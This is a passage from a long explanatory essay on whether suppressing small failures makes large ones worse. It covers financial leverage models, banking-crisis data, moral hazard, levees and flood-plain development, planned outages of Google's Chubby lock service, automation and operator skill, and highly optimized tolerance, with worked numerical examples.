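| Monthly volatility | Maximum leverage | Price fall that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.7 | 9.3% |
| 2% | 21.5 | 4.7% |

When volatility halves, the fund can borrow enough to double its leverage. A 4.7% fall is then enough to make it fail, where before it took a 9.3% fall. If volatility really has halved, the smaller fall is now as rare as the larger one used to be, so the fund is exactly as likely to fail as before.

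The fund is in much more danger if the calm was luck. If the true volatility is still 4%, prices will fall by more than 4.7% in about one of every eight months.

The other danger is forced selling. With 100 of capital and leverage of 21.5, the fund holds assets worth 2,146. A 2% price fall costs it 43, which leaves 57 of capital. To get its leverage back to 21.5, it has to sell 42% of its assets. If the fall also brings measured volatility back to 4%, the leverage limit drops to 10.7 and the fund has to sell 71%. If its leverage had been 10.7 throughout, it would have had to sell only 20%. One small fund could probably do this without affecting the price, but a large group of funds with the same assets could not.

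### Fewer large moves until the funds have to sell

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) describes a simulated market. Some traders buy and sell an asset almost at random. Ten funds buy it when its price falls below its fundamental value, and the more aggressive funds buy more for the same price gap. Banks lend to the funds up to a maximum leverage, and investors move their money to funds with good recent returns.

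When the funds don't borrow, they slightly reduce volatility by buying as the price falls, and returns stay close to a normal distribution. When they can use leverage of up to 10, most price changes become smaller, but very large falls become far more common. The sizes of these large falls roughly follow a power law, so falls of at least 20%, for example, are only about six times rarer than falls of at least 10%.

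The funds keep small price falls from growing until the funds reach their leverage limit, when further losses force them to sell. At leverage of 10, each dollar a fund loses forces it to sell nine dollars of assets, which lowers the price for the other funds. All the largest falls happened at maximum leverage. The change in the random traders' demand that set off a crash was usually ordinary.

Average leverage also rises during calm periods without any fund changing its borrowing rule. Aggressive funds borrow more, earn more while prices are stable and attract more money, so they come to control more of the market. A crash then wipes out mainly these funds and brings average leverage back down. Minsky's shift can therefore happen even if no borrower becomes more confident, as long as investors favor funds with high past returns.

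Thurner and colleagues then had banks lower the maximum leverage whenever recent volatility rose. This limit was never looser than the fixed one it replaced, and it would protect a single bank lending to a single fund. But when the maximum leverage was between 7 and 15, more funds defaulted than under the fixed limit, because all the banks tightened their limits together while prices were falling.

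*Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013) applies a similar model to Basel II, international rules that link a bank's required capital to its estimated risk. In that model, more leverage lowers volatility, which makes borrowing cheaper and allows still more leverage. This higher leverage also allows small fluctuations in the random traders' demand to set off price falls of up to 50%.

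These results fit the frequency reading because they are based on the number of actual crashes per period in the models. It is less certain how well they describe real markets. At a maximum leverage of about 7.5, the tail in Thurner and colleagues' model resembles that of American stocks, but models in which traders follow trends also produce heavy tails. The result also depends on funds having to sell. Thurner and colleagues note that if a failing fund gave its assets to the bank and the bank kept them, there would be no feedback and no systemic effect.

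### Cycles without an outside shock

*The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) presents a model in which bubbles and crashes recur without any outside shocks. Banks in the model estimate volatility from past prices and take on more leverage when the estimate is low. While prices are steady, the estimate falls, so the banks borrow and buy more, which raises prices. Eventually prices fall, the estimate rises, and the banks all sell.

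Banks' errors in predicting volatility play a large part in this. Aymanns and Farmer point out that an earlier model settled into a stable equilibrium when investors predicted volatility correctly. Banks that rely on past prices to predict it borrow too much after a calm period and sell too much after a volatile one.

*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simplified the model to one bank and one fund that doesn't borrow. With parameters roughly matched to data, prices rose slowly and then crashed every 10 to 15 years. The paper compares the slow rise to the Great Moderation, the calm period before the 2008 crisis. American securities brokers increased their leverage for several years as expected volatility declined, then halved it within one quarter during the crisis. Aymanns and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Brokers also borrow much more than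 ordinary banks.

One remedy is to reverse the rule, so that banks have to borrow less in calm periods and can borrow more in volatile ones. In both models, this helps only under some conditions. If a regulator reverses the rule too strongly, rising volatility leads to more buying, which raises volatility again. A fixed limit on leverage also works if it is low enough. Having banks adjust their leverage more slowly greatly reduced systemic risk in the 2015 model.

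Limits based on volatility aren't always harmful, though. Aymanns and colleagues found that they were the best policy when the bank was small, its leverage was low and outside shocks were large. This makes sense because a small bank can sell to protect itself without moving the price much. When the bank was large or highly leveraged, keeping leverage close to constant was better.

### The volatility paradox

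Even borrowers who understand the risk of a crisis may hold too little capital to prevent one. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) describes an economy in which experts borrow from households to own productive assets. Households can also own these assets but are worse at managing them. After large losses, the experts have to sell assets to households at lower prices, which reduces the experts' wealth further.

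The model has two sources of risk. Outside risk is the size of ordinary shocks to the economy, and internal risk is the extra price volatility that the experts create by reacting to losses. When outside risk falls, the experts feel safe with less capital and pay out more of their profits. Internal risk therefore persists however small the outside shocks become, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the volatility paradox.

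| Outside risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest internal risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.33% |
| Average time until experts start selling to households (model time) | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of time households hold some of the assets | 14.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Share of time households hold more than half | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

When outside risk falls from 5% to 0.1%, the economy spends less than half as much time in crisis and about a seventh as much time in severe crisis. A calmer environment is therefore still better by these measures, but by much less than a fifty-fold reduction in shocks would suggest.

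The second row better supports the frequency reading. From normal conditions, a crisis begins about ten times sooner when outside risk is 0.1% than when it is 5%. The total time in crisis is lower, so these crises must usually be much shorter. Whether calm makes crises "more frequent" in this model therefore depends on whether one counts how often they start or the total time spent in them.

Internal risk depends more on how far prices must fall before households will buy the assets. If households manage them badly, the experts can sell only at a very low price, which makes crises worse.

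Brunnermeier and Sannikov also model experts who insure each other, which is closer to suppression of small failures. In this version, an individual expert can lose assets even when the rest of the economy is doing well. Lenders charge extra interest for this risk, which discourages borrowing. If the experts share these losses among themselves, individual failures stop and the extra interest disappears. The experts then borrow more, and the whole system becomes less stable. Real examples include credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and securities that pool many home loans.

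The small failures had kept borrowing expensive, much as small blackouts led utilities to upgrade lines in the OPA model. But the insurance also saves real costs, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov conclude that the insurance always improves welfare if regulation makes the experts keep enough capital.

### Two centuries of volatility and banking crises

*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) is the best long-run test. It uses stock prices and records of 259 banking crises from 60 countries between 1800 and 2010, with about 3,700 yearly observations.

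The study measured each country's volatility in each year from 12 monthly inflation-adjusted returns and compared it with the country's long-run trend, estimated only from data available at the time. It tested whether volatility above or below the trend over the previous five years predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income, inflation, changes in public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

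The level of volatility didn't predict crises once Danielsson and colleagues included these other factors, but unusually low volatility did. For each percentage point that volatility was below its trend, the probability of a crisis rose by 1.01%, apparently meaning percentage points. A typical developed country has a banking crisis about once every 37 years, so this would raise its yearly risk from about 2.7% to 3.7%. The effect was smaller when they averaged volatility over one year (0.64) or ten (0.84). They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, but after a decade no longer see the calm as unusual.

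They also found evidence that calm periods lead to more borrowing. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, low volatility came before unusually high lending. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, it came before unusually high leverage in the financial sector, even after they accounted for total lending.

Since the study measures how often crises begin, a selection effect can't explain the result. But several things limit what it says about suppression:

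- Low volatility didn't predict crises between 1800 and 1913. Danielsson and colleagues point out that stock markets mattered less then and most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different incentives.
- It didn't predict them in a sample of 24 developed countries from 1967 to 2006 either, perhaps because there were too few crises.
- A "crisis" can be as small as the closure, merger or takeover of a single institution, so the result isn't specifically about the tail.
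- An economic boom could lower volatility and also lead to a crisis. The result survived further controls for economic conditions and share valuations, but these can't exclude every common cause.

The study's main limitation is that it doesn't distinguish calm that policymakers created from calm that arose by itself. So although it supports the idea that calm leads to borrowing and borrowing to crises, it doesn't show that governments cause crises by preventing small failures.

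### When policy produces the calm

Policy can produce calm by restricting what banks do or by absorbing losses. During the Bretton Woods era, which Danielsson and colleagues date from 1949 to 1972, governments took the first approach, regulating finance heavily and limiting the movement of money between countries. Volatility fell considerably, and the data contain no banking crises in that period.

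This is a problem for any general claim that artificial calm leads to disaster. The simpler explanation for why crises returned after governments removed the controls is that the controls had also limited risky lending, so banks could not respond to the calm as they otherwise would have. The return of crises could also mean that problems had built up under the controls. But in a 2016 draft, Danielsson and colleagues reported that volatility had a stronger effect where markets were less regulated, which fits the simpler explanation.

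Deposit insurance absorbs losses that depositors would otherwise bear. Without it, depositors who doubt a bank have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Even a sound bank can then fail, because it can't quickly sell its loans at full value, and its failure may frighten depositors elsewhere. A government guarantee gives people much less reason to rush to withdraw, so it can prevent both the first failure and the failures that might follow.

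The drawback is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank has 5 in capital and 95 in insured deposits that pay no interest. It can make safe loans that gain 2, or risky loans that have a 75% chance of gaining 10 and a 25% chance of losing 30.

| Average result | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | +2 | +6.25 |
| Insurer | 0 | −6.25 |
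| Total | +2 | 0 |

The owners prefer the risky loans because they can lose only 5, while the insurer pays the other 25. Uninsured depositors who understood the risk would demand enough interest to cover their average loss of 6.25. The owners would then make nothing on average from the risky loans and choose the safe ones. Insurance premiums that rise with risk, or higher capital requirements, can have the same effect.

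Minsky's borrowers take more risk because they think losses have become unlikely, whereas the owners in this example of moral hazard know the risk and expect someone else to pay. Better information about risk would help in Minsky's case but not in this one.

Central-bank support can stop forced selling. If the fund with leverage of 21.5 could borrow against its assets after the 2% fall, it wouldn't have to sell 71% of them and push down prices for other funds. Thurner and colleagues describe a bank breaking the same feedback by keeping a failed fund's assets. But crashes in their model also remove the most aggressive funds. If a central bank always rescued those funds, they would presumably keep growing, and average leverage would stay high. Thurner and colleagues didn't test such a policy.

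Brunnermeier and Sannikov modeled a rescue in which the government gives money to the experts only when their share of total wealth falls to 0.2%. With outside risk of 0.1%, this greatly reduced internal risk and improved welfare at little cost. Each expert received money in proportion to their remaining wealth, so most of it went to those who had been cautious, and there was little moral hazard.

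Real rescues often do the reverse, because the most reckless institutions are likely to need help first. The modelled rescue also has to restore all of the experts' wealth. A partial one has much the same effect as lowering outside risk, so internal risk persists. The modelled rescue was also far less effective when outside risk was 1%.

Minsky thought that greater government involvement had made profits much less likely to collapse as they did between 1929 and 1933, but that it might also make the economy more prone to inflation. His theory doesn't imply that governments should let banks fail.

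Guarantees can therefore make large failures either more or less likely, so estimating their net effect requires historical evidence. A fair comparison would need countries that introduced similar guarantees at different times. It would also have to account for governments often introducing or extending guarantees because their banks are already in trouble, which can make the guarantees look more harmful than they are.

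### Taleb and Blyth on suppressed volatility

Nassim Taleb, a former trader, and Mark Blyth, a political economist, argue more broadly that governments make political and financial systems fragile when they suppress volatility. In their view, small disturbances reveal problems and force people to adjust, so when governments prevent these disturbances, risks build up unnoticed and the system seems safe until it fails badly.

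The models support parts of this. Mutual insurance between experts removes small failures and increases leverage, and funds that steady the price in ordinary times can cause a crash when they reach their limits. In both cases, though, private firms produce the calm for profit. Ending government intervention wouldn't remove either mechanism, and the cycles in Aymanns and Farmer's model would continue without any rescues.

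The Bretton Woods period suggests that suppressing volatility is less dangerous when borrowing can't rise in response. The argument that suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely is more convincing when a government repeatedly covers losses and doesn't limit borrowing.

Nobody knows in advance which bank failures will stay small. Letting a bank fail might teach other banks to be careful, or it might start a run on them. Governments can reduce the risk of a run by protecting depositors, and still give other banks' owners a reason to be careful by making the failed bank's owners bear the losses.

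## Levees and computer services: dependence on what rarely fails

Banks and funds respond to calm by borrowing more, which leaves them less able to absorb losses. Large failures can also get worse when the protected system itself hasn't changed. A levee, the bank of earth that keeps a river off its flood plain, may be as strong as when it was built, but a flood that gets over it does more damage if a town has grown behind it.

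When a system rarely fails, more people and property can end up in harm's way, other systems can come to depend on it more, and people can lose the skill to cope when it does fail. The added exposure mainly makes a large failure more damaging. Dependence and lost skill can also make one more likely.

### White's argument about flood plains

The geographer Gilbert White wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man". In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (White, 1945), he criticised the national policy of asking whether engineers could protect a flood plain at reasonable cost, but not whether people should live there. Taxpayers paid for most of the protection, while landowners gained as their land rose in value. White thought this tacitly encouraged more people to build on flood plains.

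He was more cautious about levees. In cities, they apparently didn't cause major changes in land use, and he knew of no serious attempt to measure how much new building flood protection had led to. Flood plains can offer fertile soil, level ground and good transport routes, so he also counted some of the new building as a benefit, and greater exposure to floods is therefore not a mistake in itself.

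A later study by White's group found that average annual flood losses kept rising after 1936, even though the country spent $4 billion on flood protection over the next 21 years. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, developers moved onto flood plains even before work began on announced projects. As with the trend in American blackouts, rising losses alone don't show that the protection backfired, because the country also had more people and property that floods could harm.

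### A town that builds levees

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned this argument into a simulation of an imaginary town, which starts two kilometres from a river with no levee. It works like this:

1. The river rises. If the water gets over the levee, it destroys part of the town. The damage is greater if the water is higher or the town is closer to the river.
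2. The town raises its levee if the damage exceeded the cost of doing so and it can afford the work.
3. The flood makes people aware of the risk. If the town raises its levee, people feel safer and awareness increases by only half as much.
4. Awareness fades, halving about every 14 years.
5. While awareness is high, the town shifts away from the river. When awareness is low, the town moves closer, where trade helps it grow faster.

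The share of the town that a flood destroys is

1 − e<sup>−L/(0.01D)</sup>

where L is the water level and D is the town's distance from the river, both in metres. The levee itself raises L by half its own height, because a confined river has less room to spread. A 10-metre levee therefore stops only floods that would have reached 5 metres or less without it. The table shows what happens in a flood that would have reached 6 metres.

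| | Water level | Distance from river | Share of town destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 6 m | 2,000 m | 26% |
| 10-metre levee, town in the same place | 11 m | 2,000 m | 42% |
| 10-metre levee, town closer to the river | 11 m | 1,000 m | 67% |

If the town has also doubled in size, it loses about five times as much as it would have without the levee.

Raising the levee can also stop the town from moving away. At 2,000 metres, the town retreats only if awareness exceeds about 0.17. If a flood destroys 26% of a town where nobody remembers an earlier one, and the town doesn't raise its levee, awareness rises to 0.26 and the town moves away from the river for about nine years. If the town does raise its levee, awareness reaches only 0.13 and the town keeps moving closer. A survey of 400 people in flood-prone areas, which Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite, provides some evidence for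 the role of memory. In that survey, 90% said that experience of past floods was the main reason they were aware of the risk.

When the town could afford levees, it had fewer small floods but more catastrophic ones. This fits the frequency reading if "large" refers to the share of the town destroyed. But whether the town was better off depended on how long its levees lasted. The town with the cheapest levees grew the least when levees lost about half their height in 200 years, but the most when they lost only about 5%, although the floods that got over them were severe.

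*Socio-hydrology* presents the model as an educated hypothesis, not as a way to predict events in a particular place. The results depend strongly on its assumption that a levee raises the water by half the levee's height. It is realistic to assume that levees raise the water, though. A study of 203 river gauges in Illinois and Iowa found that levees had raised high water levels considerably, and White reported that competing levee districts on the Illinois and Yazoo rivers had raised flood crests by several feet. One district's levee can therefore make a flood more likely in the next district, even without any new houses.

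The Italian town of Occhiobello, on the river Po, had a similar history. Its population grew as people raised the levees, then fell sharply after a levee failed in 1951. People then built higher levees, and the population began to grow again.

In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015), the same group compared societies that only move away from floods with societies that also build levees. The societies that only moved away tended to suffer less when floods became more frequent.

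### How much extra building levees cause

In *A Flood of Construction*, Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimated that new levees in the United States increased the rate of residential development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but gradually weakened. The effect on the total number of houses is smaller. If the number would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, growth of 1.5% leaves about 16% more houses after 30 years.

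In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined records of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the protected flood plains than in the surrounding counties, although in some counties it slowed. According to the team's own account, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, American laws and regulations may since have reversed the effect. If so, a government can build levees without necessarily causing extra urban growth on flood plains.

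The evidence on population is less clear. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studied neighbourhoods near levee boundaries after the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose in protected areas relative to unprotected ones, but population density rose or fell depending on the comparison used. Higher prices don't necessarily mean a flood would destroy more, because part of a house's price is the value of its land.

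People may also build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect it later. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that couldn't commit to a long-term plan built a larger levee system than one that could, and three to four times as many people moved onto the flood plain. Their best design for St. Louis protected areas near the centre instead of opening up more distant land for housing.

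These studies measure building, prices and population, which leaves open whether levees reduce total losses. Suppose a fraction s of the average yearly loss comes from floods that a levee would stop, and the damage from each remaining flood grows by a factor g. The levee reduces the total loss if

(1 − s) × g < 1

If the only change is 16% more houses, g is 1.16, and the levee reduces the total loss as long as the floods it stops caused more than about 14% of the loss before it was built. If g is 5, as in the town that doubled in size, those floods must have caused more than 80%. So a levee can make the worst floods much more damaging and still be worth building. It is less likely to be worth building where rare, very large floods already cause most of the damage.

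### Chubby and planned outages

Chubby is a lock service at Google. Programs on different machines use it to agree on, for example, which of them may change a shared file. Google runs copies of Chubby's global version in different regions of the world so that it can keep working if one fails.

The global version failed so rarely that engineers on other teams began to assume it would never go down. They built services that couldn't work properly without it, and when it did fail, many of those services failed too. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running, says such over-reliance happens because users "build on the reality of what you offer", whatever reliability the provider has promised.

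Suppose a lock service fails once every two years, and the number of other services that depend on it grows from 5 out of 100 to 60. The lock service still fails at the same rate, but each failure now takes down 60 services at once. Before, losing that many would have required dozens of separate failures to coincide. Dependence therefore makes a large failure across the whole set of services more likely. A new house behind a levee, by contrast, adds to the cost of a flood but does not cause other houses to flood.

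Google's engineers responded by setting an availability target for Chubby and making sure the service didn't greatly exceed it. A target of 99.99%, for example, would permit about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If real failures haven't used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, the engineers take the service down on purpose. The outage exposes unreasonable dependencies soon after engineers add them, when they are probably easier to remove.

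A planned Chubby outage differs from a prescribed fire because it releases no stored load. It is useful for what engineers learn from it, much as utilities in the OPA model learned from small blackouts which lines needed more capacity. Unlike in a real failure, engineers can choose when the outage happens and restore the service if the damage is worse than they expected.

In a related practice called fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults to test whether a system can cope. They might stop a machine, delay messages or disconnect a data centre, then check whether other parts take over. If something breaks, they stop the test, repair the weakness and try again. Google distinguishes this from planned outages, which are meant to correct users' expectations, but notes that fault injection can help correct them too.

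Both practices make sense, but the Chubby case is weak evidence of how much they help. Google doesn't report how many dependencies the planned outages exposed or how many later failures they prevented. To measure the benefit, it could compare how many services failed in real Chubby outages before and after it introduced planned ones. Planned outages also inconvenience users, so they are worthwhile only if service owners fix the problems they find.

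Planned failure is much harder to arrange on a river. On the lower Mississippi, the government built floodways, strips of land between levees that take water from the river during very large floods. White writes that landowners strongly opposed them and wanted the same protection as their neighbours. In 1941, this opposition led the government to replace one planned floodway with more levees and a straighter river channel. White thought public ownership of the land would work better, partly because the government could then keep permanent homes out of the floodways.

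### Losing the skill to cope

Skill can greatly reduce the cost of a flood. White describes two shopkeepers in an Ohio River town whose stores stood at the same height during the 1936 flood. One moved all his goods to higher ground within six hours of the forecast, which cost him $200 plus redecorating. The other stacked his goods to stay dry in five feet of water, but the river rose several feet higher and he lost $3,000 of stock. White estimated that such emergency measures could reduce average flood losses in most urban areas by at least 15%, and sometimes by as much as 50%.

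A town that hasn't flooded for 50 years probably has few people who have dealt with a flood. If residents have forgotten only how to move their goods to safety, a flood does more damage but is no more likely. If local crews have also forgotten how to reinforce a weak levee, the river may break through a levee they would once have saved.

Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Because automation handles the routine work, operators get less practice at controlling the plant by hand, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The same problem could affect people who delegate their work to AI agents.

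In a control room, lost skill can raise the chance of a large failure, because an operator who can't correct a small fault may let it grow. But automation also reduces the number of faults that operators have to correct. Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year, and automation takes over all but one of them:

| | Disturbances left to operators each year | Share they fail to control | Serious accidents |
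|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 years |
| After automation, skill unchanged | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| After automation, skill reduced | 1 | 5% | 1 in 20 years |

The operators in the last row fail 50 times as often per disturbance, and the loss of skill removes most of the benefit of automation. Yet the plant still has half as many serious accidents as before. Automation would make it less safe overall only if operators failed to control more than 10% of the disturbances left to them. (This assumes that the automation never causes an accident itself.)

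Accident records alone can't show how much skill operators have lost, because of another selection effect. The disturbances that automation can't handle are probably harder than average, so operators would fail more often even if they were as skilled as ever. A fairer test would give operators the same simulated faults before and soon after automation, and again after years of using it. Simulators like those the nuclear industry built after Three Mile Island can also help operators keep their skills by letting them practise on rare faults.

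## Systems optimised against expected failures

A levee or an automated control room can make disasters worse because people change how they live and work around it. A system can also become fragile without any change in behaviour or build-up of load, if its designers spent their limited resources on the failures they expected.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed this idea in 1999 and called it highly optimized tolerance (HOT). *Highly optimized tolerance* argues that engineering and natural selection both balance performance against the resources needed for protection, and that the resulting designs allow occasional large failures. The danger in HOT is a side effect of optimisation, unlike in self-organized criticality, where a system reaches its dangerous state without a designer.

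### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduce the problem to a budget. Fault i has probability p<sub>i</sub> and causes a loss l<sub>i</sub>. The designer gives it an amount of protection r<sub>i</sub>, which could be firebreaks, spare parts or hours of testing, and more protection means a smaller loss. The total protection is fixed, and the designer tries to minimise the average loss:

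p<sub>1</sub>l<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>l<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>l<sub>3</sub> + …

If each loss is inversely proportional to the protection against it (l = 1/r), a little extra protection for fault i lowers the average loss at a rate of p<sub>i</sub>/r<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. If this rate were higher for one fault than for another, the designer could reduce the average loss by moving protection from the second to the first. The rates are therefore all equal in the best design, so r<sub>i</sub> is proportional to the square root of p<sub>i</sub>. A fault that is a hundred times rarer gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage when it occurs.

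Suppose a system has three kinds of fault, which make up 90%, 9% and 1% of its faults, and a total protection of 1 to divide among them. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.349. Dividing each square root by this sum gives protections of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

| Loss from each fault | Commonest (90%) | Middle (9%) | Rarest (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
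| Equal protection | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Optimised | 1.4 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 1.82 |
| Optimised, then 0.05 moved from the rarest fault to the commonest | 1.3 | 4.5 | 41 | 2.01 |

Optimising reduces the average loss by 39%, but one fault in a hundred now causes a loss above 10, which never happened with equal protection. This fits the frequency reading, but the designer hasn't made a mistake, because lowering the average loss meant allowing the large failure. The rarest fault accounts for only 7% of the lower average.

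The last row does show a mistake. Suppose a manager notices that the most common fault still causes most of the total loss, and moves 0.05 of protection from the rarest fault to that one. The loss from the most common fault falls by 7%, but the worst loss triples and the average loss rises by 11%. The manager may not find out for a long time, because there is a 61% chance that the next 50 faults won't include the rarest kind. If they don't, every recorded loss will be the same as before or smaller.

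If the 0.05 had been additional protection, the average loss would have fallen to 1.73 and the worst loss would have stayed at 13.5. In this model, suppressing common failures does harm only when it diverts resources from protecting against something else.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The optimised design also depends on the designer knowing how common each fault is. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the design loses 4.1 on average. Equal protection still loses an average of 3, whatever the probabilities are. A design optimised for the true probabilities would lose 2.6 on average.

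Optimising is worse than equal protection only if the error in the assumed fault probabilities is fairly large. If faults shift from the most common type to the rarest, the rarest must make up about 11% of all faults, instead of the assumed 1%, before equal protection is better. A designer with a record of 100 past faults would almost certainly notice an error of that size. The greater danger is therefore that conditions change after the designer has collected the data, or that the designer never listed a fault at all. A fault with an assumed probability of zero gets no protection, so in this model its loss is unlimited.

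Doyle and Carlson expect errors to matter most for improbable faults, because designers allocate so little protection against them. In their view, the more closely a design fits its assumptions, the better it performs and the greater the potential risk.

### How optimisation produces a power law

In the optimised design, the loss l is proportional to 1/√p, so p is proportional to l<sup>−2</sup>. In the example, the rarest fault is 90 times rarer than the most common one and does about 9.5 times the damage, and 9.5 squared is about 90. The losses therefore follow a power law, even though the example has no cascade or critical point.

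The exponent depends on how quickly losses fall as protection increases. If the loss is proportional to r<sup>−β</sup>, the same argument makes p proportional to l raised to −(1 + 1/β). For forests, Doyle and Carlson set β at 2, because a firebreak is a line that protects an area. Halving the distance between firebreaks doubles their length per hectare and cuts the area of each patch to a quarter. With β at 2, the exponent is −1.5.

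This prediction closely matched data on 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service between 1986 and 1995, and it also matched three other sets of fire data. The standard self-organised criticality (SOC) forest model gives an exponent of about −1.15, which fits much less well. Setting β = 1 fit the data on 130,000 downloads of web files.

The match is weak evidence that design shaped these fires. Doyle and Carlson accept that nobody optimised the forests in this way. They also report that fires without human intervention seem to have similar exponents, and suggest that natural barriers might act as firebreaks. The California brush fires that Keeley and colleagues studied fit β = 1 instead, which they attribute to unusually rugged terrain. A good fit doesn't show much if researchers can choose β after seeing the data.

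*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to get one for failure sizes, though it concludes that two such assumptions are enough, rather than three. The assumption about protection matters because failure sizes follow an exponential law if the loss falls only with the logarithm of protection, as it does in data compression.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a forest model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* and found an exponent of −2.5 for the distribution of fire sizes. (This is not the Newman who worked on blackouts.) Doyle and Carlson had treated the relation between probability and loss as if it were that distribution. Newman, Girvan and Farmer also accounted for how much of the forest has each probability of a spark, which makes the distribution steeper. They note that their exponent is quite different from the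 −1.5 of real fires. HOT may well explain why designed systems have heavy tails, but it doesn't give one dependable exponent.

### Where the large failures are

Carlson and Doyle consider the power law the least important feature of HOT. They care more about where a designed system is fragile, and they demonstrate this with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a paper that followed the one from 1999, describe it like this:

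1. The designer knows how likely a spark is to land on each cell.
2. Starting with an empty grid, the designer adds trees one at a time. Each goes wherever it most increases the yield, meaning the share of cells expected to hold living trees after one spark.
3. A spark lands. If it hits a tree, the whole connected group burns.

If trees grow at random instead, the yield rises until the forest is dense enough for one connected group of trees to span the grid. Beyond this critical density, a single spark can burn much of the forest, so adding trees lowers the yield. The designed forest can be far denser because its empty cells form firebreaks, and it reaches yields above 0.9. At the same density, its average fire is much smaller than a random forest's.

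The firebreaks are close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare, so the large patches of trees between them are all where the designer expected few sparks. If sparks then land evenly across the grid, a forest designed for the old pattern has more large fires than small ones, and the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size.

The designed forest is also very sensitive to flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. The damage is presumably worst where a small patch that gets many sparks borders a large one that gets few, because the frequent fires in the small patch can then spread to the large one.

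In a random forest near its critical density, by contrast, moving a few trees hardly changes the distribution of fire sizes, and it makes no difference where sparks are likely to land. Carlson and Doyle therefore suggest that a system is probably HOT if a small rearrangement or a change in outside conditions radically alters how it behaves.

In a sandpile near criticality, almost any grain could start the largest cascade, so a planner trying to prevent large failures can do little except lower the load. A system with highly optimised tolerance (HOT) has large failures only for particular inputs. In principle, a tester could find these failures by trying inputs that the designers considered unlikely, though there may be far too many to try them all.

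Carlson and Doyle say that their forest isn't a realistic model of any particular system, but they see the same pattern in many technologies. A computer network copes well with the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in its software. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) adds that the mechanisms that make a system robust can also make it fragile in new ways. The Iberian blackout is a possible example. Relays were meant to protect power stations from high voltage, but they disconnected stations that had been holding the voltage down.

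Such examples are easy to find after a failure, so they don't establish how common the pattern is. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, took a more systematic approach, measuring how sensitive three models of cell division were to changes in each of their parts. They reported that fragile mechanisms in the models were targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials, which suggests that the fragile parts matter in real cells. But almost any complicated system has parts that are more sensitive than others, so this doesn't establish HOT's stronger claim that protecting some parts made others fragile.

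### A designer who fears large losses

*Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes specialised structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour as inevitably intertwined. But the size of the worst failures depends partly on the designer's objective. A designer who minimises the average loss treats one loss of 100 as no worse than a hundred losses of 1, and few people responsible for a forest or a power grid would agree.

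Newman, Girvan and Farmer therefore modelled a designer who dislikes large losses more than in proportion to their size. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, this designer values the outcome at

(1 − s)<sup>α</sup>/α

With α = 1, only the average loss matters, and the result is the HOT design. Lower values of α represent greater fear of large fires, and below zero the designer will do anything to avoid losing the whole forest. The power law then holds only for the smaller fires, and the largest ones become much rarer than a power law would give. This design is called COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

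Even the most cautious of these designers gave up less than 2% of the yield. In a forest of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5.

The same approach works in the example with three faults. A designer who minimises the average of the squared loss should make protection proportional to the cube root of the probability:

| Designer's aim | Worst loss | Average loss if the probabilities are right | Average loss if they are really 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 |
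|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 13.5 | 1.82 | 4.14 |
| Lowest average squared loss | 7.6 | 1.92 | 3.06 |
| Equal protection | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

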